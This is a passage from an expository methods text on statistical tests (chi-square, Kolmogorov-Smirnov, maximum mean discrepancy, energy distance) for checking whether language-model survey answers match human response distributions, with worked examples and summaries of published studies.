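Hong and colleagues' chi-square tests rejected a match between GPT-3.5-Turbo and people on most questions. They also calculated the share of subgroups for which the test rejected a match on each question. With chi-square, this share rose from around 0.35 on the questions where people agreed most to 1 where they were most divided. With Kolmogorov-Smirnov, it rose from about 0.2 to about 1. They used the standard cut-off for D, which makes the test reject too rarely on multiple-choice data, so their Kolmogorov-Smirnov results probably understate the mismatch.

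A model that puts nearly all its answers on one option would produce this pattern. If the model always says yes, the total variation distance is 0.05 when 95 percent of people say yes and 0.50 when half of them do.

Other early work found models that erred in the opposite direction. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They took the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters "A", "B" and so on as its next word, and rescaled them to sum to one, rather than sampling answers.

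Every model favoured the option labelled "A", whatever that option was, and the smallest models had the strongest bias. When the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", small models favoured "I" too. This supports their suggestion that models favour a letter when it is also a word that often starts English sentences.

A model can favor whichever answer is labeled A. Averaging over all orders of the options removes this bias. In one illustration, the question is whether a person gave birth in the past year. With "yes" as option A, the model gives probabilities of 0.82 to A and 0.11 to B. With "no" as option A, it gives 0.80 to A and 0.15 to B. After rescaling, "yes" gets 88 percent in the first order and 16 percent in the second. The average is 52 percent, although most people answer no.

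Across the survey, once the order of the answers was random, base models (trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions) chose each answer almost equally often on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more. GPT-4's responses were the closest to the census, but they were closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model can seem to represent one group better than another just because that group's answers are more evenly split. A model that answers every yes-or-no question 50-50 has a total variation of 0.05 from a group that splits 55 to 45, and 0.30 from a group that splits 80 to 20. It therefore seems to represent the first group much better, though its answers have nothing to do with either group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this trend in the census data and in several opinion surveys. It can explain why Santurkar and colleagues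 found in 2023 that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Those groups had the most even answers within the categories of income, ideology and religion.

This seems to conflict with Hong's result, because a model that spreads its answers evenly should do best, not worst, on divided questions. Option order may explain some of the conflict. A model that always picks "A" gives the same answer every time if the order is fixed, but an even spread of answers if the order is random. Randomising the order therefore stops letter bias from favouring a particular answer, but it can also make that bias look like diversity of opinion. Passing on an evenly divided question is weak evidence that a model matches the population unless the model also does well on lopsided questions.

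Newer models still show order effects. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversed the options on US attitude questions and found that 9.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed, compared with 1.1 percent when they reran the same prompt. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the response scale moved the average answers of the much smaller Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Didenko and colleagues conclude that shuffling the options remains the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text. Neither telling the model that the order is random nor asking for step-by-step reasoning eliminates the bias.

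In an appendix to the 2024 census study, the researchers had each model fill in the whole questionnaire instead of answering single questions, and included its earlier answers in the prompt for each new question. This produced 100,000 synthetic records per model, or 500 for GPT-4 because of the cost. They mixed these with an equal number of real census records and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier correctly labeled more than 90 percent of held-out records for every model.

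That accuracy puts a lower limit on the total variation (TV) distance between the two kinds of record. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has accuracy (1 + TV)/2, so 90 percent accuracy means that TV is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The paper mistakenly gives 0.9, but 0.8 is still very large. This distance compares whole records, including which answers go together, so it doesn't imply a gap that large on any one question.

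### Results from 2026

Newer models still fail these tests on most questions, though by widely varying amounts. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) compared real respondents' answers to more than 300 questions with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given a thousand personas from each of three sources. The model's answers passed a chi-square test on 0 to 3 percent of questions, depending on the survey and the personas.

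That pass rate counts every failed question equally, however large the error. On one failed question, about satisfaction with social life, 92 percent of personas chose the second of five options, compared with 47 percent of people, and the total variation was 0.51. On another, people split 2,603, 2,256 and 48 across three options, and personas split 449, 537 and 13. The total variation was only 0.08, but chi-square was about 22 with two degrees of freedom because the human sample was so large.

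The smaller error might matter more in practice, because the personas got the most popular answer wrong. RADIUS therefore also scores whether the model and the people rank the options alike. When Łajewska and colleagues reproduced another team's fine-tuned model, they found that fine-tuning had reduced the total variation on 82.5 percent of World Values Survey questions. On 45.9 percent of those questions, the model's top answer still differed from the people's.

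On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US attitudes, a bell-shaped curve over the options that ignores the content of the question was closer to the human answers than the personas were. Its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.25, compared with 0.31 to 0.38 for the three sets of personas.

The direction of the error can depend on the model. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models use six personal characteristics to predict how 340 respondents answered the same survey. Of the respondents, 70 percent agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 percent were neutral and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent would disagree. From these shares, D is at least 0.30 for both models, above a standard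 cut-off of 0.104, but the errors are in opposite directions.

Gemini 3 Flash's average was only 0.05 points too high on a five-point scale, but it put 63 percent of its answers on one option. None of the three models put more than 5 percent on the neutral option. Huang and Lee used each respondent's most common answer over ten runs, which could have narrowed the spread by itself. This choice made little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, whose answers had 26 percent of the human variance with this method and 27 percent with one random run per person. Pew Research Center also reports, based on its own experiments and other studies, that AI estimates understate disagreement in public opinion.

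Survey results are often online, so a model could match them by memorising its training data. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 Koreans said which instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions, and how many packs. One of its baselines ignored the promotion and always predicted the pooled human distribution.

| Outcome and distance | Pooled human baseline | Best model |
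|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy (Jensen-Shannon) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Which brand (Jensen-Shannon) | 0.074 | 0.014 |
| How many packs (Wasserstein) | 0.641 | 1.467 |

The models did well on brand choice, where the promotion had a large effect and appeared in the prompt. No model beat the baseline on quantity. Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in average quantity, but three other models came closer to the human distribution, so ranking the models by that error would have put the wrong one first.

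This baseline is hard to beat. It uses the same answers it has to predict, which a researcher without human data could not do, and Moon and colleagues note that the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly. The study covers 52 young respondents and one product, so it can't show how models perform on consumer choices in general. A pooled baseline is still worth including, because a distance of 1.467 packs is hard to judge without one.

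### Asking for a distribution instead of sampling answers

All of these comparisons need a distribution from the model. Researchers commonly get one by asking the model for a single answer many times and counting the results, or by asking it to state the percentage of people who would choose each option.

Chen and colleagues tried both with four models and two surveys. They gave each model a person's demographic profile and asked either for that person's answer or for the probability of each answer, then pooled the results. The table shows the range of Jensen-Shannon divergences from the human answers.

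| Survey | Single answers | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 |
| World Values Survey (63 countries) | 0.232–0.382 | 0.037–0.046 |

The last cell leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which gave invalid output 85 percent of the time when asked for probabilities on that survey.

A model's individual answers can differ from the probabilities it states if it always gives each profile the most likely answer. If 60 percent of every kind of person would say yes, a model answering this way says yes 100 percent of the time, whereas a model that states probabilities can say 60 percent. Across nine tasks, *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that stated distributions were closer to human ones than sampled distributions were in most cases. The difference can be extreme when there are many possible answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*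 (2026), 300 separate requests to name a travel destination produced only two destinations, while a single request for a distribution produced about 35.

A good stated distribution doesn't show that the model answers as the population does. Distributional pluralism concerns the sampled distribution, which is how often the model gives each response. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that when the stated and sampled distributions differ, a distance can be smaller for a distribution that nobody would observe by sampling from the model. For example, a model could state that 40 percent of people oppose a policy and still answer "support" in every conversation.

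A model can match the population's overall distribution of answers more closely and still misrepresent the groups within it. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in the answers of the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

Stated percentages also need a different test, because they are not a sample and have no sample size. The usual choice is a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the human counts with those that the stated shares predict:

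χ² = Σⱼ (aⱼ − nqⱼ)²/(nqⱼ),

again with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If a model stated the shares from the first example, 20, 60, 18 and 2 percent, then the 200 people's answers would give 87.8 instead of 22.9. Most of this comes from "strongly disagree", which 20 people chose when the stated shares predict 4. A stated share of zero is fatal if even one person picks that option.

Stated percentages can still help produce realistic answers. A program could ask the model for a distribution and then draw each answer from it with a random number generator. The answers would vary as much as the stated distribution does, and a two-sample test on them would be valid. Passing the test would support a claim about the model and the random number generator together, but not about how the model answers when simply asked the question.

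## Kernel tests and the maximum mean discrepancy

The chi-square test needs answers that repeat, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs answers that can be ordered. Written replies usually meet neither requirement. A kernel test needs only a kernel, a function that scores how similar two responses are and corresponds to an inner product of their features. Researchers have built kernels for numbers, sentences, gene sequences and graphs. The test compares the average similarity within each sample, human and model, with the average similarity between the two samples. If replies from the same sample are more alike on average than replies from different samples, the distributions probably differ.

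### The largest gap in averages

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from a different idea and arrive at the same calculation. Take any function f that turns a response into a number, average it over the people's responses and over the model's, and look at the gap. With f(t) = t the gap is the difference in means. If the two distributions are identical, the gap is zero for every f. If they differ, at least one bounded continuous function has a gap. So one can search for the function with the largest gap, which defines the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

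MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of [E f(X) − E f(Y)],

where X is a random human response, Y is a random model response, and F is the set of functions allowed in the search.

F can't contain every continuous function. A wiggly enough function could be high at every human answer in a finite sample and low at every different model answer, even if both came from the same source. Gretton and colleagues therefore allow only smooth functions built from a kernel. For numbers, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

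k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 when a = b and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. A function in F is a sum of such bumps (or a limit of such sums), f(t) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(zᵢ, t), with heights that satisfy Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ 1. Sharp wiggles need large heights of alternating sign, so this limit rules them out.

The search has an exact solution. The best f is proportional to E k(X, t) − E k(Y, t), the average similarity of t to people's responses minus its average similarity to the model's. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function. Putting it back into the definition gives

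MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same sources. These are the average similarities within and between the two groups. (A kernel built from plain distances turns this into the energy distance, up to a constant factor.)

### Six answers worked by hand

Suppose three people answer a numerical question with 0, 1 and 2, and a model answers 1 three times. Both means are 1. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, equal answers have similarity 1, answers one apart have 0.6065, and answers two apart have 0.1353. The averages over all ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself, are:

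- among people, (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.6065 + 2 × 0.1353)/9 = 0.6330
- among model answers, 1
- between people and model, (0.6065 + 1 + 0.6065)/3 = 0.7377

The squared MMD is 0.6330 + 1 − 2 × 0.7377 = 0.158, so the MMD is 0.397. The witness function is lower at 1, where the model's answers are concentrated, than at 0 and 2. Its average is −0.26 over the people's answers and −0.66 over the model's, and the difference is the MMD.

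This estimate is biased upwards because an answer is always perfectly similar to itself. The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairs. With m human answers and n model answers it is

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

For the six answers, the unbiased estimate is −0.026. It can be negative, even though a squared distance can't, because the estimates must fall on both sides of zero to average zero when the distributions match.

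With equal sample sizes, the biased and unbiased versions give the same p-value in a permutation test. The total similarity in the pooled sample is fixed, so both versions increase with within-sample similarity and rank the relabellings in the same order. With unequal sample sizes, the p-values can differ. The two versions are easy to confuse. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which applies the test to gene sequences, calls its estimator unbiased but gives the biased formula.

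There are 20 ways to label three of the six answers "human". In 8 of them, one side gets 0, 1, 2 and the other gets 1, 1, 1, which gives 0.158 again. The other 12 put the 0 and the 2 on opposite sides, which gives 0.192. Every relabelling therefore gives at least the observed value, so p = 1.

With 30 answers per group in the same proportions, ten people each answer 0, 1 and 2, and all thirty model answers are 1. The biased estimate is still 0.158, and the unbiased one rises to 0.145. But only about two relabellings in a million now reach the observed value, so a researcher who used 9,999 shuffles would almost certainly report p = 0.0001, the smallest value possible with that many shuffles.

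Gretton and colleagues also derived a threshold that needs no shuffling and holds for every distribution. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and n answers on each side, the test rejects when the biased MMD exceeds √(2/n) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))). At n = 30 and α = 0.05 the threshold is 0.89, more than twice the observed 0.397. With the same proportions, it would take about 150 answers on each side for the MMD to exceed the threshold. Because the threshold must hold even for the worst possible distribution, the test has much less power here than one that sets its threshold by shuffling the observed answers.

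Shuffling also takes little compute at survey sizes. A researcher computes the similarity of every pair once, 79,800 pairs for 400 answers, and each shuffle only adds up the same numbers in different groups. For very large samples, *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version that runs hundreds of times faster but loses about a factor of √2 in power. The lost power matters more than the speed when collecting human answers is the main expense.

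### What a kernel can miss

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic for numbers and vectors, but the product kernel k(a, b) = ab is not, because its squared MMD is the squared difference in means. That difference is zero for the toy data and would stay zero with a million answers in the same proportions.

Gretton and colleagues mention a less obvious failure, which is that the degree-two polynomial kernel can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. Suppose half of a population answers 2 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 4, while a model answers 3 three-quarters of the time and 1 and 5 an eighth of the time each. Both distributions have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, so the degree-two MMD between them is zero, even though the people are split into two groups and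 the model mostly gives the middle answer.

Such a kernel is fine for a narrower claim. For example, a researcher who claims only that the means agree could use the product kernel, but passing a test with that kernel would not support a claim that the whole distributions match.

For answers from an unordered list, the simplest characteristic kernel equals 1 when two answers are the same option and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)², the sum of the squared differences between the two groups' shares for each option. In the earlier chi-square example, "agree" accounts for 70 percent of the squared MMD and "strongly disagree" for only 11 percent, although "strongly disagree" accounted for nearly half of the chi-square statistic. So both tests can detect any difference given enough answers, but with 200 answers they can vary a lot in which differences they detect.

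The qualification "given enough answers" is important because Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ. Their construction applies, for example, to a model that has stored the written replies of 40,000 people, all different, and outputs one of them at random. Its distribution differs from the population's because it can never produce a new reply. But 200 draws from it contain no repeats about 61 percent of the time (the paper's bound of 63 percent is slightly too high), and then no test, even one with a characteristic kernel, can distinguish them from the replies of 200 new respondents.

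### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth matters as much as the type of kernel. In the example with 30 answers a side, raising σ from 1 to 10 puts all similarities between 0.98 and 1, lowers the squared MMD to 0.00003, and raises the p-value from about 0.000002 to 0.83. The p-value rises because a wide Gaussian responds mainly to differences in means, and the means of the two samples agree exactly. Any relabelling that moves the means even slightly apart therefore gives a larger MMD than the real data. The small MMD does not by itself explain the high p-value, since relabelled data give small values too.

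A bandwidth near zero has the opposite problem, because only identical answers count as similar. This is harmless when there are three possible answers, but with precise measurements or text, hardly any two responses are identical, so shuffling barely changes the statistic.

The same 60 answers give a squared MMD of 0.67 with a bandwidth near zero, 0.158 with a bandwidth of 1, and 0.00003 with a bandwidth of 10. A published MMD therefore means little unless the kernel and its bandwidth are also reported. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) makes this point and compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests instead of by their MMD values.

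The most common choice of bandwidth is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. For the toy data this gives 1, the value that worked. Relabelling the points does not change the pooled sample, so choosing σ this way keeps the permutation test valid. Gretton and colleagues present the heuristic only as a compromise between the two extremes.

It works badly when the distributions differ on a finer scale than their overall spread. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two distributions whose nine clusters have the same centres but different shapes. Even with a well-chosen bandwidth, a Gaussian kernel is limited here because it treats every direction and region alike.

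Their answer is to train the kernel. For large n, the probability of rejecting is approximately

Φ(√n MMD²/σ₁ − r/(√n σ₁)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimate, and σ₁/√n is the standard deviation of the estimated squared MMD when the distributions differ. The term with √n in its numerator dominates as n grows, so the best kernel is roughly the one that maximises MMD²/σ₁. Maximising the MMD alone would not do. Multiplying a kernel by 100 raises its squared MMD a hundredfold and leaves the test exactly as it was.

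The kernel they train has the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw data. The small constant ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes wrong. Liu and colleagues train it on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest. Without the split, the kernel would have learned the accidental differences between the two samples, and a valid test would have to retrain it after every shuffle.

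How much a deep kernel helps depends on the data. With 400 real and 400 computer-generated images of handwritten digits, the trained deep kernel had a power of 0.996, compared with 0.363 for a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was trained in the same way. On particle-physics data with only four measurements per event, the difference was small. With 3,000 events in each sample, the deep kernel had a power of 0.403 and the Gaussian kernel 0.376.

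Training a kernel is also harder when one sample is a mixture. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, trained such kernels to separate human writing from the output of older models such as GPT-2 and ChatGPT. When the machine text came from several models, the variance of the estimate rose sharply and the test's power became unstable. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the part of the training objective that pulls all the machine texts together, so they dropped it during training but kept the ordinary MMD for the test. A study that pools answers from many models, as Patel and colleagues did with 26, would face the same problem. A study that compares a model with a mixed human population might too, though Zhang and colleagues did not try that.

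The main objection to splitting survey data is that 200 respondents might leave only 100 for the test. MMDAgg, a procedure by Schrab and colleagues, avoids splitting by aggregating over bandwidths. It computes the MMD at many bandwidths on all the data and rejects if any value exceeds the threshold for its bandwidth. Trying many bandwidths would normally produce too many false rejections, so the procedure raises all the thresholds together until the overall false rejection rate is α. It uses resampling to determine how far to raise them, which accounts for neighbouring bandwidths giving nearly the same result. Dividing α by the number of bandwidths would ignore this similarity and lose power.

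*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes MMDAgg as minimax up to a very slowly growing factor, meaning that the smallest difference it reliably detects shrinks with sample size almost as fast as for any possible test. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance how smooth the difference is. MMDAgg is probably the safest default for a researcher with a few hundred respondents and no firm idea of how the model errs. A newer alternative, from *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026), constructs a random path from one sample to the other and checks whether it looks the same in reverse, as it must if the distributions are equal. In their experiments, this matched or beat leading kernel tests.

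### Broad and narrow differences

Aggregating over bandwidths still leaves the choice of the MMD itself. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, start instead from the ratio of the two probability densities, r(t) = P(t)/Q(t). An f-divergence averages some convex function of this ratio, with f(1) = 0:

D_f(P‖Q) = E f(r(Y)), with Y drawn from Q.

Different choices of f give the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the χ² divergence, total variation and others. Ribero and colleagues estimate the ratio r with a kernel formula on one part of the data, compute the divergence on the other part, and get a p-value by permutation. The formula includes a penalty, called regularisation, that keeps the estimated ratio from fitting noise. They also test penalised versions of the divergences. The penalised χ² divergence is an MMD with a modified kernel, which they call DrMMD.

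No single test was best across the experiments. When the two distributions differed by a gentle wave, the ordinary MMD did best. When they differed by a narrow spike holding about 1 to 5 percent of the probability, DrMMD did better than the MMD at every spike size, and the MMD had little power against the smaller spikes. The combined test f-Agg, which uses the same kind of aggregation across divergences, came close to the best individual test on the wave.

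A model could differ from people broadly, by being a little too agreeable on every item, or narrowly, by matching them except for a stock refusal in 2 percent of its replies. A test with a broad kernel could easily miss the narrow difference. A researcher who has only a vague idea of the likely fault therefore has a reason to use the combined test.

### Kernels for text

These tests can be used on text as well as numbers, given a similarity score for each pair of texts. Gao and colleagues compare three simple scores. Here y and y′ are replies, split by a program into tokens (words or fragments of words).

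- The one-hot kernel is 1 if the replies are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The all-substrings kernel goes through every possible run of tokens, multiplies the number of times it occurs in y by the number of times it occurs in y′, and adds up the results.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which y and y′ have the same token.

To see how they differ, treat each word as a token and compare three replies with "I feel safe here":

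| Reply | One-hot | All-substrings | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel safe here | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| I feel very safe here | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| I feel unsafe here | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The extra word "very" shifts everything after it out of position, so of the last two replies, the Hamming kernel gives a higher similarity to the one with the opposite meaning. The all-substrings kernel ranks them correctly here, but only because of the words the replies happen to share.

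The one-hot and all-substrings kernels are characteristic for texts of limited length, but the Hamming kernel is not, because its average features give only the share of each token at each position. Suppose half of the people say "strongly agree" and half say "weakly disagree", while half of the model's replies are "strongly disagree" and half are "weakly agree". In both samples, the first word is "strongly" half the time and the last word is "agree" half the time, so the Hamming MMD is zero even though the samples have no replies in common.

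### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues nevertheless found the Hamming kernel the most useful of the three for auditing companies that sell access to language models. These companies can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. They can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made. Either change alters the distribution of the output, often without the customer knowing.

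To measure statistical power, Gao and colleagues prepared 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit and watermarked versions of five open-weight models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each 100 characters long. The models continued each fragment for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Each test compared two samples of 250 completions, with about 10 per prompt in each sample. The kernel assigned zero similarity to completions of different prompts. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten sets of prompts.

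At this sample size the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4 percent across the different changes. False rejections stayed near the nominal 5 percent. The choice of kernel made an enormous difference, as the power figures for Llama 3 8B show:

| Change to the model | Hamming | One-hot | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 4-bit | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 8-bit | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

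The one-hot test had no more power than a test that rejects at random 5 percent of the time, because identical completions are rare in a sample this small. The Levenshtein kernel is exp(−d), where d is the number of edits that turn one text into the other. It seems to have performed poorly because its bandwidth was too small. Two completions that are 30 edits apart have a similarity of about 10⁻¹³, which is almost the same as the zero that the one-hot kernel gives them. Dividing d by a value such as its median might have helped.

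Longer completions make the problem harder because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. As Gao and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 50 tokens, the one-hot and count-based tests gained a little power up to about 5 tokens and then lost most of it. The Hamming and all-substrings tests held up better, but the Hamming test's power against the 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.93 to 0.38 when it compared texts character by character, over about 1,000 characters. Its power rose to 1.00 with 50 completions per prompt.

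The Hamming test's power against the 16-bit versions started low and rose slowly with more samples, while some of the other tests eventually reached full power. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Hamming kernel does not capture the kind of difference that exists between 16-bit and full precision, which is the risk with a kernel that isn't characteristic. This hardly mattered for their purpose, because they regard 16-bit precision as an acceptable way to run a model.

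They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a provider's version of a particular model) from nine providers in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if the test rejected equality with both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights at the 1 percent level, in at least half of ten repetitions. Eleven endpoints failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar. The size of the MMD helped them interpret the failures. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as Llama 3 8B was from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. The providers have changed their systems many times since, so the result is weak evidence about them today.

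### Why people are a harder reference

To test whether a model answers as people do, one could run the same code with 250 human replies in place of Meta's weights, but the result would mean something quite different.

In the audit, both samples come from language models with the same prompt, vocabulary and length limit. An honest provider satisfies the null hypothesis exactly, so any difference in the distribution of text, even in punctuation, is evidence of tampering. People, however, make typing errors, skip capitals and stop after six words. A model could express every opinion as often as the population does and still fail a Hamming test at once because it writes "I feel safe in my neighbourhood." where people write "yeah its fine". The rejection would be correct, since the distributions of text differ, but it would not be evidence about opinions. Comparing embeddings instead of characters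 changes which differences affect the result, but researchers still have to choose which differences should count.

Gao and colleagues compare replies only within a prompt, so their test needs several human and several model replies to each prompt. If a researcher writes a persona for each respondent and includes it in the prompt, each prompt has only one human and one model reply, and there are no within-sample pairs to average. Swapping the human and model labels then leaves the statistic unchanged, so p is always 1. To get a usable test, the researcher has to give some weight to pairs of replies from similar personas, for example by multiplying the similarity of the replies by the similarity of the personas.

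Gao and colleagues obtained most of their p-values by drawing 1,000 fresh pairs of samples from the reference model, and used permutation only as a check. Researchers can't draw new human samples at will, so permutation is the only practical method of the two when the reference sample is human. Extra model output is a weak substitute for extra respondents. When Gao and colleagues held one sample at 250 and raised the other from 250 to 10,000, the Hamming test's power increased only slightly.

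The most basic difference is that no one expects a model to match people exactly. Ribero and colleagues met a similar difficulty with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. The result is usually expected to have the same distribution as a model retrained without those examples. Their MMD test rejected every unlearning method they tried, but it also rejected models they had properly retrained from scratch with only a different batch size or half as many training steps.

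They replaced the question with a relative one, using three samples to test whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This test never rejected the properly retrained models but still rejected three of the four approximate methods. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on survey answers could similarly test whether the tuned model is closer to the population than the original was. A positive result would show progress, but the tuned model could still be far from the population.

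## Energy distance and the energy score

A Gaussian kernel converts the distance between two answers into a similarity. The energy distance skips this conversion and averages the distances themselves. If X and X′ are independent human responses and Y and Y′ are independent model responses, the squared energy distance is

D² = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|.

For numbers, |X − Y| is the absolute difference. For embeddings, the vectors that a trained model assigns to texts, it is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The name "energy distance" comes from a resemblance to formulas for potential energy in physics. Some papers call D² itself the energy distance.

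In the toy data from the kernel tests, people answer 0, 1 and 2 and the model answers 1 three times. The average distance is 2/3 between the groups, 8/9 among people and 0 among the model's answers, so D² = 4/3 − 8/9 = 4/9. This estimate includes self-pairs, and leaving them out gives 0.

On a scale with options one step apart, D² also equals twice the sum of the squared gaps between the two running totals, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic uses only the largest gap. The two invented surveys used earlier to compare that statistic with chi-square illustrate the difference. The energy distance p-values here are large-sample approximations to those that shuffling would give.

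| Survey | Chi-square | Kolmogorov-Smirnov (shuffled) | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives too many middling answers | 0.00004 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| Model leans towards one end | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

The energy distance does better than Kolmogorov-Smirnov on both, but it treats every step on the scale as equally large. A researcher who thinks the step from "agree" to "disagree" is bigger than the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" would have to space the options differently.

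### An MMD without a bandwidth

Statisticians developed the energy distance separately from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the two are the same thing up to a constant. Choose any reference point z and define the kernel

k(a, b) = ½(|a − z| + |b − z| − |a − b|).

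Then D² is twice the squared MMD with this kernel for any z, so the two statistics give the same p-value in a permutation test. With z = 0 and answers that are never negative, k(a, b) is the smaller of a and b. For the toy data, the average similarity is 5/9 among people's answers, 1 among the model's, and 2/3 between people's answers and the model's. The squared MMD is therefore 5/9 + 1 − 4/3 = 2/9, which is half of D² = 4/9.

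This kernel has no bandwidth. Multiplying all the data by 10 multiplies D² by 10 but doesn't change the p-value, whereas with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth the p-value could change. D² values from different embedding models can't be compared, because the models may place texts on different scales. The p-value does depend on the relative scale of the coordinates. If each response is a duration and another number, recording the duration in minutes instead of hours makes differences in duration 60 times as large, which gives them more weight in the distance.

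Sejdinovic and colleagues show that one can also tune the energy distance by raising every distance to a power q between 0 and 2, and that q works much like a bandwidth, with small values picking up finer differences. The usual energy distance fixes q at 1. In their simulations, q = 1 did about as well as a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth when two distributions differed in their means. The two also performed similarly when one distribution had a ripple added to it, but q = 1/3 made almost no errors even for very fine ripples.

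The Gaussian kernel had a major advantage over the energy distance with q = 1 when the distributions had the same mean but different variances in one dimension. The advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew, until both tests did poorly. A researcher looking for too little spread in multivariate answers should therefore not rely on q = 1 alone.

### Distances that work, and the trouble with cosine

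The energy distance requires finite average distances. Survey scales and embeddings of bounded length always meet this condition. Open-ended numerical answers usually do too, but their distances have no upper limit, so one person who types 90,000 instead of 90 can dominate the statistic. A Gaussian kernel limits this effect because its similarities cannot fall below zero.

The distance must also be of negative type. This means that for any points z₁, z₂, … and any weights αᵢ that add up to zero,

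Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ ρ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ 0,

where ρ is the distance. Without this property D² can be negative. Suppose two human replies are 2 apart, three model replies are all 2 apart from each other, and every human reply is 1 away from every model reply. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, yet D² = 2 − 1 − 4/3 = −1/3, even with self-pairs included. A researcher who asks a language model to rate how different two replies are could easily end up with such distances.

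Euclidean distance satisfies a stricter condition, strong negative type, under which D² is zero only if the distributions are identical. Cosine distance, the most popular choice for embeddings, does not meet this condition. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which for vectors of length 1 is half the squared Euclidean distance. It therefore corresponds to q = 2, where D² depends only on the means. *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that the energy distance becomes a squared difference of means as the exponent approaches 2.

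In a two-dimensional example with embeddings of length 1, half of the human replies point north and half south, while half of the model's replies point east and half west. The two groups have no reply in common, but both average to zero, so the cosine version of D² is zero. Using the angle as the distance also gives zero, since 2 × 90° − 90° − 90° = 0°. Euclidean distance gives 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83.

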